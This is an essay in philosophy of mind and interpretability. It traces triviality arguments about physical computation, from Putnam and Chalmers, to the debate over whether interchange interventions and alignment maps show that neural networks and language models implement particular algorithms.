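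The proposal to add laws to a Ramsey sentence had the same problem. There we chose a new set of grains for each possible situation, just as we now choose a new row of machine states for each possible setting of the dial.

### Adding inputs

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong kind of program to consider, because they only go through a fixed sequence of states and eventually repeat. In an automaton with inputs, the next state depends on the input as well as the current state, so a clock that runs the same way whatever its input will usually go to the wrong state.

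Putnam gave a second argument to cover automata with inputs and outputs. He accepted that a rock doesn't take keystrokes and print text, but claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, the view that mental states are only dispositions to behave in certain ways.

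Chalmers finds that this argument also fails as it stands, but that a small addition, an input memory, makes it work. An input memory is a part that goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs, as a tape recorder with unlimited tape would.

His example compares a simple automaton that only outputs zero with one that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we attach a dial and a tape recorder to a device that runs the simple automaton, each state of the tape corresponds to one series of inputs, so we can map it to whatever state the prime-testing automaton would be in after those inputs. When another input arrives, the tape goes into a state that maps to the correct successor. The dial covers any states that the automaton wouldn't reach from its starting point. The device therefore runs the prime-testing program according to the definition,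 although it never tests whether a number is prime.

This result is much more relevant to neural networks than the rock is. The mapping covers every possible input, so it would survive any further testing with new inputs. The recording satisfies the description, yet the system doesn't use it to produce the output. Chalmers considers requiring the states to be causally relevant, but he isn't sure this would work. The real prime-testing automaton also outputs zero whatever its calculation shows, so its calculation has no effect on the output either.

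### Separate parts

Chalmers prefers to solve the problem by describing programs in more detail. The states of a finite automaton have no internal structure, but most real computations involve many parts that affect one another. He therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, whose overall state is a list of component states. A rule for each component determines its next state from the input and the current states of all the components. To run such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the right transitions must follow from every combination of component states.

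A two-digit binary counter shows how much this adds. It goes 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. The right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes only if the right digit was 1. If we treat each pair of digits as a single state, a clock can implement the counter.

Suppose instead that each half of a rock has to hold one digit, and that each half contains a clock that goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and starts again. In the left half, readings 1 and 2 count as the digit 0, and readings 3 and 4 as 1. In the right half, 1 and 3 count as 0, and 2 and 4 as 1. If both clocks start at 1, the rock goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11, as it should. But if the left clock starts at 1 and the right clock at 2, the digits are 01, so the next state should be 10. The clocks move on to 2 and 3, which gives 00. The left half goes wrong because nothing in the right half affects it.

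We can try to repair this by making each part record everything that happens in the others. Chalmers shows that such a system could satisfy his definition, but its records would grow exponentially. With three components, each record has to include the previous records of all three, so it triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers is satisfied that no system we could meet would run a complex program this way. He still thinks his definition should exclude the imaginary system, perhaps by requiring the same causal mechanism behind every instance of a transition, but he leaves the details open.

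The requirement of separate regions is essential. Suppose a single clock holds both digits of the counter. The left digit is 1 when the clock is at 3 or 4, and the right digit is 1 when it is at 2 or 4. Each pair of digits then corresponds to exactly one reading, so we can change the right digit without changing the left one by moving the clock from 1 to 2. Every combination has the right successor, and a clock is enough again. Chalmers proves in general that if the components don't have to be independent, any system that runs the version of a program without components also runs the version with them.

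But requiring separate regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a variable's contents to wherever there is free space, so the variable has no region of its own. Chalmers accepts that a weaker kind of independence might be enough, but does not say what it would be.

### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers's reply defeats Putnam's argument about the rock. The parts of an ordinary rock do not affect each other in the way a complex program requires, so learning that something runs such a program is informative. It is less clear whether Chalmers has found the right conditions for running a program.

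In his 2009 article on triviality arguments (*Online Papers*), Godfrey-Smith summarises the dilemma that functionalists' descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour. He thinks functionalists can escape, but only by revising popular views about the autonomy of functional description, its supposed independence of physical detail. For example, they could exclude gerrymandered mappings by requiring that the physical states corresponding to a machine state resemble one another. Whether something runs a program would then depend partly on what its physical states are like, which many functionalists wanted to deny.

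He also questions how strictly to read the requirement about combinations. Our test of the two clocks combined the left half of the rock in a state from the first minute with the right half in a state from the second. The same test on a person might combine one part of a child's brain with another part of that person's brain at eighty, and it would hardly matter if the result didn't work. But if we exempt all such mixtures, the two clocks pass again. Only some mixtures should count, and the definition does not specify which.

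Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account cannot simultaneously be clear, avoid triviality and explain computation in purely non-mental terms. One of his objections concerns Chalmers's plan to cover other kinds of computer by translating them into combinatorial-state automata. Such a translation can preserve all of a machine's outputs and still misdescribe how the machine produces them. That would matter a great deal in cognitive science, where researchers often agree about what people can do but disagree about how they do it.

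Other philosophers have questioned the attempt to define physical realisation. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats it as a basic concept, on the grounds that most interesting concepts, such as cause and knowledge, resist definition in other terms. This may be right, but it doesn't help much in settling disputed cases, such as whether "r₁ or r₃" realises A.

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that a claim about implementation isn't trivial once the context settles how to regard the system. Putnam's rock supports this up to a point. If we have agreed that r₁ and r₃ count as A and that r₂ and r₄ count as B, it is false that the rock goes through A, A, B, B. But we chose the mapping after finding out what the rock did. It would be much more impressive if someone chose a mapping first and it then fit the next four minutes.

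Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers that transitions a system never makes should make no difference to what it experiences. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that running a program produces consciousness, but less of a problem for someone who only wants to know how a system works, since that includes how it would respond to other inputs.

Finally, even under a demanding definition of implementation, a system may run more than one program. Shagrir points out that theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to run several complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts this and compares it to a computer with two programs open. He thinks this doesn't make implementation trivial as long as most systems don't run most programs. Even so, an interpretability researcher who finds that a network runs one algorithm can't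 rule out that it also runs another.

### Interventions on networks

Chalmers had no way to set the parts of a brain to chosen states and see what happened next, but researchers can do this with a neural network as often as their computers allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds on his account by treating the components of a combinatorial-state automaton as the variables of a causal model. Asking what would happen if a component were in a different state then means asking what an intervention on that variable would do.

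If researchers only watch a network process inputs, they are in much the same position as Putnam with his rock. They can find activation patterns that match an algorithm's states, but those patterns may have no effect on the output, like the recording attached to the device that outputs zero. An interchange intervention is a stronger test because it combines part of one run with the rest of another, as we did with the two clocks. In the network that adds three numbers, an idle record of the inputs would fail this test because swapping its contents would leave the total unchanged.

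The test is weaker than Chalmers's definition in one respect, because an interchange intervention uses only values that occur on some input, while he requires the right transition however the system gets into a state. This restriction is a sensible but partial answer to the worry about strange mixtures. There is little reason to care what a network does with activations that no input could produce, but swapping parts of two runs can itself create such a pattern.

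It is harder to justify requiring a separate part for each variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network for comparing two pairs of objects, where one pair of neurons records whether the first two objects match and another pair does the same for the other two. Earlier work could not find such a division into groups of neurons in a network trained on the task, but rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal one. If we required each variable to have its own neurons, we would have to say that the trained network doesn't run the algorithm. That seems too strict, for much the same reason as with virtual memory.

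Alignment maps relax the component requirement by letting the parts be coordinates instead of neurons. A rotation relaxes it only slightly, but an arbitrary invertible function can extract "separate" parts from a layer in the way we read two "separate" digits off a single clock. Chalmers had already shown that the component requirement adds nothing for automata when parts can be defined this freely, and Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks that pass every interchange intervention.

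## Untrained language models that pass the causal test

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, if a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some alignment map makes them match on every interchange intervention. This holds whatever inner variables the algorithm has and however the network computes its answers.

The algorithm is then called an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of the network. "Distributed" means that we may apply an alignment map to each layer before intervening on it. "Input-restricted" means that we only set a variable to values it takes on some input or after other swaps of this kind. Researchers normally use this standard, so the theorem doesn't depend on an unusually lax definition.

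The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs could all go on a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for text, because every text is a finite string from a fixed vocabulary.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information in the input.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For any answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
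- The network has enough room for the algorithm. It needs at least one activation for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that respect the order of the calculation, and at least one spare activation in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The assumption about information requires only that different inputs produce different activations, even if the differences are tiny. It may look the least likely of the assumptions because a network that answers yes or no seems to have discarded nearly everything by the end. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information in its input. Two inputs could produce identical activations only if some weight had exactly one particular value, and the chance of drawing that value from a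 continuous range is zero. They also compared a small trained network's hidden states for 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two alike, and nine repeats gave the same result.

The assumption about reachable outputs can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to allow every word in a large vocabulary to be the top prediction for some input. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

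### A network with four inputs

The proof is easiest to follow in a network small enough that we can list everything it does. Suppose a network takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and correctly outputs "same" for 00 and 11 and "different" for 01 and 10. It has one hidden layer with two activations, so each input corresponds to a point in a plane. The four points are all different because the layer keeps all the information in the input.

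We want to show that the network runs an algorithm with one inner variable, V. The algorithm copies the first digit into V and then compares V with the second digit. We need an alignment map with two new coordinates, one to carry V and one to spare. The trick is to give every input its own value on *both* coordinates:

- 00 becomes (1, 1)
- 01 becomes (2, 2)
- 10 becomes (3, 3)
- 11 becomes (4, 4)

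On the first coordinate, 1 and 2 count as V = 0, while 3 and 4 count as V = 1.

If we take 01 as the base and 10 as the source and swap V, the coordinates change from (2, 2) to (3, 2). No input produces this combination, so we are free to choose which point in the plane it stands for. The algorithm now has V = 1 from the source and a second digit of 1 from the base, so it outputs "same". We therefore look for a point that no input reaches and from which the network happens to output "same", and let (3, 2) stand for it.

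The same procedure deals with every other swap. The table gives the output that the algorithm requires for each combination:

| | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V from 00** | same (natural) | different | same | different |
| **V from 01** | same | different (natural) | same | different |
| **V from 10** | different | same | different (natural) | same |
| **V from 11** | different | same | different | same (natural) |

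The four natural combinations are ordinary runs, which we assume the network gets right. For the other twelve, we need six unvisited points that lead to "same" and six that lead to "different". If the network outputs "same" at one point without a tie, it also does so at every point close enough, which gives us a patch of points to choose from. We would have enough points even if the list of inputs were endless, because the combinations could also be listed and a patch of the plane has more points than any list can hold.

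In a deeper network, we repeat the construction layer by layer. The spare coordinates in each layer keep a complete record of the earlier variables, so we can always work out what the algorithm would do next.

The same method would have worked for other choices of V. If V had been the second digit, or had recorded only whether the input was 10, we would have filled in the table differently and chosen other points.

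Each coordinate in this construction works like the input memory in Chalmers's example, because its value reveals the whole input. Unlike that memory, it passes every interchange intervention, because a swap changes the output as it would in the algorithm. But the network never compares V with the second digit after a swap. We made that comparison when we filled in the table, then chose points where the network would give the answer we wanted. Sutter and colleagues describe their general construction as a form of extreme overfitting, which means fitting individual cases instead of a pattern.

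### Learning a map from data

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. A researcher might never find one, since a map specially constructed to fit every case seems unlikely to turn up by chance. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for maps with distributed alignment search (DAS), the usual method for such searches.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to solve two problems. Researchers had previously tried out groups of neurons one after another, which takes too long in a large network. They had also assumed that each variable has its own neurons. DAS instead starts with an arbitrary rotation of a layer's activations and improves it in small steps:

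1. Choose how many of the rotated coordinates each variable gets.
2. Swap the variable's rotated coordinates from a source into a base, as in the example with the 20-degree rotation.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the output that the algorithm predicts for the same swap.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to make the predicted output more probable, and repeat with new inputs.

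The network stays fixed during distributed alignment search (DAS). Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps they kept out of the search. DAS checks only the final output, so a map that produces the right outputs counts as sufficient evidence that the chosen coordinates carry the variable.

Sutter and colleagues ran the search with three families of map:

- The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable has to correspond to a group of neurons. The search adds neurons to the groups one at a time.
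- An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the activations without changing any distances or angles. Each new coordinate is a direction in the original space, as in the original version of DAS.
- A reversible network can bend the space as well as turn it. It typically splits the activations into two halves and adds to one half some complicated function of the other. We can always undo this step by subtracting the same function, so the whole map is invertible. More or wider layers give a more flexible map.

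### Comparing two pairs

Their main test used a version of the task with two pairs of shapes, known as hierarchical equality. Each "shape" was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the answer was "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on about a million examples until it was more than 99% accurate. They tested it against two algorithms. One works out whether each pair matches and compares the results, and the other first works out only whether the left pair matches.

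Geiger and colleagues found a rotation with 100% IIA for the algorithm with both comparisons. In the replication, orthogonal maps also fitted both algorithms better in the earlier layers, and IIA fell substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used orthogonal maps would conclude that the network represents the two comparisons in its early layers, while one who used the reversible network would find no difference between layers.

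In the third layer, we can tell whether the network or the map is comparing the pairs. As Sutter and colleagues define the network, only a weighted sum separates this layer from the output. With an orthogonal map, the coordinates that we copy in for the left pair therefore contribute the same amount to the score for "true" whatever the right pair is. But to match the algorithm, "equal" must contribute more than "unequal" when the right pair matches, and less when it doesn't. No orthogonal map can achieve this, so IIA had to drop. A weighted sum can't compare two separate results, so the network must have finished its comparison by this layer. When the reversible map scores nearly 100% there, the map itself must be comparing the pairs as it converts the coordinates back into activations.

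Sutter and colleagues also ran the search on copies of the network with random weights. With the most flexible map, IIA in the first layer exceeded 80%, where guessing gives about 50%. As the network was trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar scores. All these scores came from new inputs, so the maps had not just memorised the examples used in the search.

The researchers failed to fit one algorithm, which copies the first of the four shapes into an inner variable and then does everything else in a single step. IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The reversible network scored over 99% on its training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1,280,000. They think the most likely explanation is that the network could memorize a thousand special cases but not a million.

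This algorithm is probably so difficult because the map has to recover the exact numbers in the first shape to carry out a swap, and the network preserves them only as very small differences between hidden states. In the third layer, the closest two states with the same correct answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for states with different answers. An algorithm can therefore fail with a map of limited flexibility but pass with an unlimited one. This one might also have passed with a slightly larger reversible network.

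Testing the method on a network whose algorithm we already know would be more convincing. Sutter and colleagues did this with a task that has three pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair and the first outer pair both match, does the same for the middle pair and the other outer pair, and then checks whether either result is true. Another first checks whether either outer pair matches, then combines the result with the middle pair. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables.

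The researchers trained one network to store the variables of the first algorithm in particular neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same with the second algorithm. In that layer, the identity and orthogonal maps gave essentially perfect IIA for the algorithm each network was trained to run, but only about 75% for the other algorithm in the first network and 65% in the second. With reversible maps this difference almost disappeared, and the second network had perfect IIA for both algorithms. So a flexible enough map can't be used to identify which algorithm a network runs, even when the network was trained to run a particular one.

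### Juana and Kristi

Interpretability researchers care about systems quite different from small networks that compare lists of numbers. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested language models on indirect object identification, the task in the earlier example with Mary and John. In one of their sentences, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". They checked only which of the two names the model gave a higher probability.

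The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The answer is the second name if the order is ABAB, as in "Juana and Kristi ... Juana gave it to", and the first if it is ABBA, as in the mango sentence. Copying the variable from an ABAB sentence into the mango sentence should therefore change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. The sizes range from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learn the task. In each model, they used a million swaps to search for a map from the middle layer to new coordinates, and they assigned half of those coordinates to the variable.

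With reversible maps, IIA was perfect in untrained models of every size. These models have random weights, so they can't contain a mechanism for tracking who gave what to whom. The search also found an alignment in the two small models after training, although IIA was lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models end training with their activations concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

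The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. A model that fails the task can still pass the causal test, which maps activations to new coordinates, swaps some of them between two sentences, and maps the result back. If the sentences differ, the swap can create a new combination of coordinates, which the map can send to activations that produce the right name. If a sentence is swapped with itself, the activations come back unchanged, so the model gives its usual wrong answer whatever the map. A perfect score in a model that can't do the task therefore means that the test contained almost no swaps of a sentence with itself.

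We could rule out the untrained models by checking their ordinary accuracy on the task. This check wouldn't help with a trained model that does the task well, because an equally flexible map would fit that model whether or not it used the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also tested the largest model at different stages of training. The model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but a reversible map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage they tested, including before the first step. With four layers, IIA dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying mostly on how common each word is. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close only when training was complete, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

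A failed search is weak evidence that no map exists. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the search made no visible progress for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly succeeded, so anyone who stopped it early would have reported a failure. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model with different random starting points, they found no map for one trained version, even though it does the task. They attribute this to the search, which they had not tuned extensively.

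### New names

In the main experiment, the search and the test used different sentences but the same names. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the largest model, testing with names that had not appeared in the search. Even the reversible map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well.

This is their most encouraging result for anyone who wants to keep using the method. A trained model presumably represents the order of two names in much the same way whatever the names are, so a map that works for some names works for others. An untrained model has no such shared representation, and its map probably relied on how particular names happened to affect the activations. The theorem doesn't conflict with this finding, because it doesn't cover whether anyone could learn the map from a limited set of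 examples.

But testing on new inputs isn't enough. In the task with two pairs, every test used new random numbers, and the flexible maps still scored over 80% on a network with random weights. In networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to run a known algorithm, the maps also scored almost perfectly for the wrong algorithm. The test with new names separates a model that has learned something about the task from one that has not, but it may be much less useful for deciding which algorithm a trained model has learned.

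### Complexity against accuracy

Researchers had already faced a similar problem with probes, because a powerful enough probe can compute a property that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues argue that alignment maps have the same problem, because a more flexible map raises IIA but makes it harder to tell whether the result is due to the map or the network.

Researchers who study probes have proposed several partial solutions. They have used control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, and counted the information needed to describe the probe. None of these methods settled how complex a probe should be.

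We face the same choice when deciding how complex an alignment map can be. Simple maps may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated way, but if we allow any map, every algorithm passes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a point between the two extremes.

In the largest Pythia model, the simplest map that gave a perfect score became simpler during training, so comparing maps can still distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. But the difference is one of degree, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model runs the algorithm has to decide how simple the map must be. A defender of a minimal notion of implementation could reply that the model runs the algorithm under every one of these maps, and that something other than implementation makes a description explanatory.

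### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers avoid the dilemma by allowing only linear maps, based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information in directions or linear subspaces. The theorem no longer applies, because a linear map can't handle each combination separately. An orthogonal map on 16 activations has only 120 adjustable parameters, and the same 120 have to work for every swap.

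This restriction resembles Lewis's appeal to natural properties, and it meets Newman's demand for evidence that the restriction excludes something. In networks whose algorithm was known, orthogonal maps gave low scores to the wrong algorithm. They also fit Pythia almost perfectly only after it was fully trained. An IIA of 100% is therefore more informative with a linear map than with an unrestricted one.

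It is harder to show that linear maps are the *right* ones to allow. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect networks to use directions. Networks do much of their computation with weighted sums, which can easily read and change a direction. Many models also rescale their activations at every layer, so information is more likely to survive in the activations' direction than in their length. Many experiments support this expectation too. Researchers have found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and moving activations along them changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

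*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that evidence that one feature is linear doesn't justify assuming that another is. The survey distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Only the strong hypothesis would justify using linear maps for every variable, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a version of it "almost certainly false" for transformers. Evidence for linearity may also be circular, because a researcher who searches only with linear methods will find only linear features.

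The best-known exception is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Others include numbers, which models place on a helix, and sentence structure, which a curved probe recovers better than a linear one with the same number of parameters.

Some of these exceptions are compatible with linear alignment maps. A circle lies in a plane, and researchers can use an orthogonal map to express that plane as two coordinates and copy both from one run to another. Olah and Jermyn, whom Sutter and colleagues cite, argued in 2024 that the hypothesis has always concerned whether features behave linearly when added or scaled, not how many dimensions they have. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations are considered the same. The circular representation of the days of the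 week refutes the claim that every feature is one direction, but every variable could still have its own linear subspace.

Probe results are also weaker evidence here than they seem, because a nonlinear probe may read sentence structure in a form the model doesn't use. Testing whether the model uses that form would require an intervention, but if the intervention uses a nonlinear map, its success may again be due to the map rather than the model.

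This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether language models contain any real exceptions. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues say they know of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model. They do discuss an exception outside language models, in a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. The network stores a sequence by giving each position a different scale, so no position has its own fixed direction.

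Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear encoding is already strong. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes that evidence as growing and also shows that linear maps can find spurious features. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different standards. Geiger and colleagues ask for a variable that the model uses and that no linear subspace captures, and neither a circle nor a successful probe is enough to show this. But the lack of a confirmed example is weak support for linearity while researchers have no reliable way to confirm one.

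Even if every feature were a direction, orthogonal maps might still be too strict. A layer with a thousand activations can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, and that a linear method can still read them. Most of those directions would have to overlap slightly, so copying one feature from another run would also change the features it overlaps with. An orthogonal map could therefore miss a real variable that the network stores linearly, or find it only approximately.

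A perfect score with a linear map can also leave it unclear what the variable represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a rotation with 100% IIA for an algorithm whose inner variable records whether the first word implies the second. But they could split this variable into a representation of one word and a representation of the other. Those coordinates stored both words but not yet the relation between them. They could find no such split in the task with two pairs, so that network did seem to represent whether the shapes matched.

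Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the names task because the scores of those maps closely follow the model's ability. They admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to think the feature is linear. In the grammar example, the agreement direction has some independent support, since a single neuron in Gemma responds to it and adding it to Spanish sentences changes the verb. There may be no independent reason to think a feature is linear if researchers know it only through the search that found it.

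## Two logic circuits that differ only in their inner variable

Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on alignment maps that nobody could write out in full. Geiger and colleagues raise the same problem in their paper on computational explanation, using two small logic circuits. The map between the circuits is a single logic gate, so we can check everything by hand.

Both circuits do the task with two pairs, using four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. They use only one kind of gate, match(*x*, *y*), which outputs 1 if *x* and *y* are equal and 0 if they differ.

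Circuit M compares each pair and then compares the results:

- B₁ = match(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = match(A₃, A₄)
- C = match(B₁, B₂), which is the output

Circuit M∗ also compares the first pair, but it gets the final answer from all four inputs in one step:

- D₁ = match(A₁, A₂)
- D₂ = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise
- C = D₂, which is the output

No part of M∗ uses D₁. The circuit also has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can recover that information by comparing D₁ with D₂:

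| First pair | Second pair | B₁, B₂ in M | D₁, D₂ in M∗ | match(D₁, D₂) | C in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| different | different | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

match(D₁, D₂) has the same value as B₂ in every row. We can therefore re-describe M∗ by keeping D₁ under the name B₁ and defining B₂ as match(D₁, D₂). This loses no information, because we can recover the original variables with D₁ = B₁ and D₂ = match(B₁, B₂).

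### Setting B₁ to 0

So far we have only watched the circuits run, and Putnam's rock example shows that this establishes little. The harder test is whether M∗ still behaves like M when we interfere with it.

If we hold B₁ at 0 in circuit M, B₂ still records whether the second pair matches, so the output is 1 exactly when the second pair differs.

Holding D₁ at 0 in M∗ does not work, because nothing reads D₁. With all four inputs at 1, D₁ and D₂ both start at 1. After the change they are 0 and 1, and the output is still 1, where M would give 0. The change also affects too much, because under the re-description B₂ becomes match(0, 1), which is 0, although the second pair still matches.

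To change B₁ alone, we have to hold D₁ at 0 and give D₂ a new function. We need match(0, D₂) to equal match(A₃, A₄), so D₂ must be 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. If the second pair matches, D₂ is 0, B₂ is match(0, 0) = 1 and the output is 0. If the second pair differs, D₂ is 1, B₂ is match(0, 1) = 0 and the output is 1. Both outputs agree with M.

(Geiger and colleagues' text fixes D₁ at 1 for this intervention. By their own map that would set B₁ to 1, so it is presumably a slip, and their argument doesn't depend on it.)

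The other interventions work similarly. To set B₂ to 0, we leave D₁ alone and make D₂ equal to 1 exactly when the first pair differs. Each change also has to allow for earlier ones. If we have already set B₂ to 1, D₂ no longer depends on the third and fourth inputs, and setting B₁ to 0 should fix D₂ at match(0, 1) = 0. If we do this, we can set B₁ and B₂ separately or together, in either order, and M∗ always does what M would do.

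### Implementation as control

Geiger and colleagues call this relation abstraction under translation. It is causal abstraction where any alignment map can serve as the translation, so we may re-describe the system's variables in any reversible way before grouping some and ignoring others.

They hold that a system implements an algorithm only if it meets this condition. They initially leave open whether to limit the translations, but they are inclined not to, and without limits M∗ implements M. They rely on a popular account of causal explanation, on which we explain something by showing what would have happened if things had been different, and how to control it. We can use M to answer such questions about M∗ completely and correctly, and to change one variable while leaving the others as they were. If that is all we want from a causal explanation, it is hard to see what M lacks.

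This also affects how they read the theorem. They compare it with older results, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome such results because they let us infer something about the inside of an agent from its success. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we could similarly read the new theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of whichever algorithm we like.

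However, we learn little from the recipe about how the network works. The translation between the two circuits is reversible, so M also implements M∗. If we know only that a device implements M in this sense, we can't tell whether it compares the second pair separately, which was the only interesting difference between the circuits.

Whether M∗ implements M depends on D₁, even though removing D₁ doesn't change how M∗ calculates its answers. M has seven variables and so 2⁷ = 128 possible settings, and M∗ has the same number. Without D₁, M∗ has only 64. No one-to-one function can turn 64 settings into 128, and grouping variables only reduces the number, so the circuit without D₁ doesn't implement M.

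Geiger and colleagues also ask what in M∗ could mean "the first pair matches", since the experimenter has to rewire D₂ to put the circuit into that state. They conclude that the meaning belongs to the operation of setting B₁ and not to any set of ordinary states. This is consistent, but it locates the representation in something only an experimenter does. Most people who say that a network represents something mean something that happens when it runs undisturbed.

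### What an explanation has to add

Geiger and colleagues share the intuition that a device built like M∗ doesn't really use algorithm M. They think the intuition is about explanation. In their view, "M∗ implements M" is true but may be a poor explanation of how M∗ succeeds.

They illustrate the difference with a child. Psychologists have long used the task with two pairs to test whether people and animals can recognise a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can learn it, and children manage it from about the age of two with some help from symbols. Suppose a child has learned the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses M, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she only has to compare the arrows instead and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If she fails, we should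 conclude that her inner state stood at most for sameness among faces, not for sameness in general.

We would not expect this of a child who worked like M∗, because she has no separate comparison of the second pair that could be extended to arrows. But if her single step from four inputs to the answer contains a hidden comparison of the second pair, a more detailed description would show that she uses M after all.

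Geiger and colleagues therefore propose that an explanatory mapping should predict what the system will do beyond the cases already examined. By this standard, a true implementation claim may explain nothing. Prediction matters because researchers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, often want to know how it will respond to more training, and study tasks with no exact boundary, such as summarising a text. Geiger and colleagues also accept that a simple algorithm that fits a network imperfectly can explain more than a complicated one that fits exactly.

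They make one exception, for explaining a single, exactly specified behaviour of one system at one time. There, they find it hard to imagine what more we could ask for than abstraction under translation.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

The position would have little practical value if inner variables did not help predict new behaviour. The main evidence Geiger and colleagues cite is *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, were right on five tasks: picking the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to reveal nothing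 about Harry Potter.

Their best method first uses DAS to find the inner variable on questions the model gets right. In the task with cities, the variable is the country. To judge the answer to a new question, they copy the variable's value from the run on that question into runs on several old ones. If the model answered "Peru" to the new question, it should now also answer "Peru" to the old ones. If it does, it probably found its original answer in the usual way, and the method predicts that the answer is right. Otherwise, it must have found the answer in some other way, and the method predicts an error.

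The researchers compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. They then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency symbol or the language of the names, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence scores are from the best of several versions.

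| Task | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at the last word | Copying the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, original | 96% | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, new currency symbol | 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, original | 98% | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, in Chinese | 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |

The probe did better than copying the variable on the original prices. With a new currency symbol, the probe was little better than guessing, while the score for copying the variable fell by only about 0.05. Copying the variable was the best method in eight of ten altered versions of the five tasks, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The method was less useful where they knew little about the mechanism. On the original exam questions, it scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence.

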